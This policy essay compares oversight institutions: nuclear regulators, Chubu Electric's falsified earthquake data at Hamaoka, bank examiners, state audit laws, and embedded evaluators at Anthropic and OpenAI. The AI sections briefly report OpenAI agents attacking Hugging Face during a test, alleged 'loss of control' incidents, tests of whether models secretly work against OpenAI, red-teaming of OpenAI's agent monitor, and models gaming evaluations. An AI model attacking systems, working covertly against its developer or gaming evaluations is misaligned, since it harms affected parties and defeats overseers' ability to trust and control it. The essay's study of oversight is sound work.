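Formal dissent channels are a remedy for warnings that managers soften or shelve. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel that was not involved in the decision reviews the opinion, a senior manager rules on it, and the employee can appeal.

Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this channel in 2013 to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner proved that essential equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his view in 2014. He may have been wrong, but the procedure required the agency to answer him in writing, and outsiders could later read both sides. The seven NRC engineers who petitioned the agency over the Byron fault did so as private citizens,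 which suggests that staff do not always expect the internal channel to work.

An agency can also assign staff to argue against its prevailing assessments. Israeli military intelligence created a small unit to do this after the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. According to Israeli press reports, the unit's head repeatedly warned that conflict could be close in the weeks before Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Senior officers continued to believe that Hamas did not want a war.

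Psychological experiments suggest that official doubters may have little effect partly because people can easily dismiss an objection when they know it is someone's job to raise it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared groups in which one member really disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate, and found that the real dissenter prompted more original thinking. A challenge team still costs little, and it can help if the director has to answer its warnings in writing by a fixed date. The team should also include people who have argued for the minority view before.

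### Japan's new nuclear regulator

Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima disaster. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which opened in September 2012, was an independent commission outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power. A new law gave the NRA power to make existing plants meet new standards and restricted its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. But most of the NRA's first employees came from the old regulator, since few other people in Japan knew how to do the work.

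The NRA has used its powers to block restarts. In 2021 it barred TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, from restarting another plant because of serious security failures there, and it lifted the ban in December 2023. In November 2024 it issued its first outright refusal, for the Tsuruga No. 2 reactor, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. During that review, NRA staff noticed that the operator had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its documents.

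Japan's effort to correct these habits has led to slow reviews and less nuclear power. Only 13 of its 57 commercial reactors were operating in January 2026 (AP, 2026), although local opposition and court cases have also kept reactors closed.

The Hamaoka plant, on the coast west of Tokyo, shows how much the new regulator, the NRA, still depended on companies. A very large earthquake is likely in the area eventually, so the decisive number in the review was the strongest shaking the plant might have to withstand. Chubu Electric, the owner, applied to restart two reactors in 2014 and 2015. The NRA broadly approved the company's estimate of that shaking in September 2023, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026).

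Chubu had told the NRA that it generated 20 simulated earthquakes and used the one closest to their average. But employees first picked the earthquake they wanted, then chose 19 others that made it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reported that a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

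An invented example shows why this was hard to spot. Suppose a fair set of simulations would range from 800 to 1,200 units of shaking and average 1,000, but the company wants to design for 900. It runs hundreds of simulations, keeps 19 that average about 900, and submits them with the one it prefers. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find that the company's preferred simulation is indeed the closest to the average of the 20. She can detect the selection only by asking how many simulations the company ran, or by running some herself.

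The NRA learned of the problem from a whistleblower in February 2025, 17 months after approving the estimate. It investigated, and Chubu admitted the fabrication that December. In January 2026 the NRA halted the review and said that even the parts it had already approved would have to start again or might be rejected. Chubu withdrew its applications in September, after the committee found that employees had felt pressure from senior managers (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026)). Chubu's president and chairman resigned. Most recently, the company submitted an improvement plan on 26 November (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)).

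Chubu deceived the NRA, so habit cannot be the whole explanation. The NRA also responded much more firmly than its predecessor was known for doing. But it had accepted Chubu's account of how it chose its data, just as the old regulator had relied on TEPCO for tsunami estimates. Independence and new powers made the NRA better at acting on what it knew, but did not give it a routine for checking the most important calculations. Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineer at Nagaoka University of Technology, told The Japan News that such data requires highly specialised knowledge, so few people inside the company could have checked it either.

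### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to let outsiders see more of how they work. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that on 29 September both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

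Embedding addresses the lack of information and access that most outside testers face. They usually see a model only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and now works inside OpenAI, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. But the argument fits the facts, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

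By December, both companies had started. The two most detailed agreements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Speaking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | OpenAI approves the employees, though Apollo can suggest others |
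| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto, but can remove narrow categories of information | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence |

METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much from a report, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

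OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for secretly working against OpenAI and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends trying to prove or disprove a developer's specific safety claims in this way. This approach gives the evaluator a clear question and makes vague reassurances harder to publish. But an evaluator whose access is limited to the agreed claims may miss a danger that nobody thought to include.

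Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several researchers think OpenAI has fallen short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they talk in any depth. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

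OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the industry closely, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and said that nobody had forced it to do this, but he agreed that it had not kept Altman's promise.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, employees who heard the story have a reason to say less. At Hamaoka, a whistleblower's tip uncovered what years of official review had missed.

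### Who chooses the evaluators, and who hears from them

Both companies choose their own evaluators, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting company Accenture, directly, but has also discussed arrangements in which non-profits use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter which says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and should never accept payment that depends on their findings.

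Goodfire's position is similarly awkward. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on its goodwill. METR is unusually open about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on an earlier pilot with several companies, where it says that the need for good relationships affected its judgement. It offered companies a way to leave the pilot quietly and set a fairly high bar for challenging their requests to remove information. Choosing evaluators by lot, as in Gujarat, would reduce this pressure, because no company could decline to invite METR back.

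The evaluators have nevertheless produced critical work. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November.

The results go to the company and, after any redactions, to the public. No regulator is required to receive them or respond. In Gujarat, the auditors' reports went to an agency that could close factories, and the factories most at risk of closure made most of the reductions in pollution. If METR finds that a model is dangerous and Anthropic disagrees, METR can publish its view but cannot delay the model's release. Embedded evaluators may therefore help an AI safety regulator notice and examine a danger, but someone else has to act on what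 they find.

More access will not fix weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that evaluation results often reveal little about how a model will behave outside the tested setting. Rost similarly argues that disclosure loses much of its value when a system can recognise and game its evaluation. Embedded evaluators can partly address this by examining how models behaved in ordinary internal use.

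### Resident bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Working on site also does not guarantee that examiners will catch problems. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners based at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office made bets that eventually lost about $6.2 billion. The examiners learned of the problem from the press. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data on those trades out of its regular reports and that the examiners had not noticed the gap.

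The agency then asked a team that included supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review its work. In December 2013 the reviewers advised it to reconsider basing whole teams inside banks, partly because examiners who spend years there may lose their objectivity. The agency kept resident examiners, but in 2014 it announced that it would rotate them more formally and give a larger role to specialists at headquarters who could compare banks.

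Nuclear inspectors have had similar problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long based at least two inspectors at most nuclear plants and normally moves them after seven years. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. Inspectors at the plant had known about acid deposits but had not recognised how serious they were.

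NRC engineers at headquarters had been more worried because they had seen cracks at similar reactors. They drafted an order to close Davis-Besse by the end of 2001, but managers let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision. The agency's chairman denied this. The NRC needed both the headquarters engineers, who knew about the cracks elsewhere, and the people at the plant, who saw the deposits.

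AI evaluators mostly lack that wider view so far. Clubic reports that METR has teams working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but that even its researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see what the team embedded at Anthropic finds. This restriction protects trade secrets and makes companies more willing to open their files, but it also makes it harder to notice that models at two companies have begun to misbehave in the same way. A regulator could collect the findings confidentially and compare them, as the EU AI Office tried to do with its questions about the summer's incidents.

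Team size is also a problem. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He may be right, although large teams can miss things too, as the 65 examiners at JPMorgan did. Six people who choose their own questions may do better than 60 who read the reports a company sends them. Whatever their number, bank examiners have a clear advantage because banks must respond to their formal findings.

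### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Laws can require outside checks, so a company cannot cancel them when they become inconvenient. Illinois has adopted an audit requirement for frontier model developers, and California has provided for a public registry of AI auditors. Neither has been in use long enough to show whether it changes how companies behave.

Under most audit laws the company hires and pays the auditor, so an audit requirement alone does not remove the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues found. An auditor that only checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework will also pass a developer that follows a weak one.

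A registry can address a different problem, which is that anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. It gives the state a list of auditors and a place to record complaints. It does not show that the listed auditors are competent, and companies still choose their own auditors unless the law says otherwise.

California could still build a better system on the registry. If the state knew which auditors were qualified, it could assign them by lot, pay them from a fund that all the developers paid into, and send someone else to repeat part of the work. The auditors' reports would have to go to an official with the power to demand changes. In November 2026 the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has tested that claim yet, but the state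 can use the case to demand records that OpenAI could withhold from the evaluators it invites.
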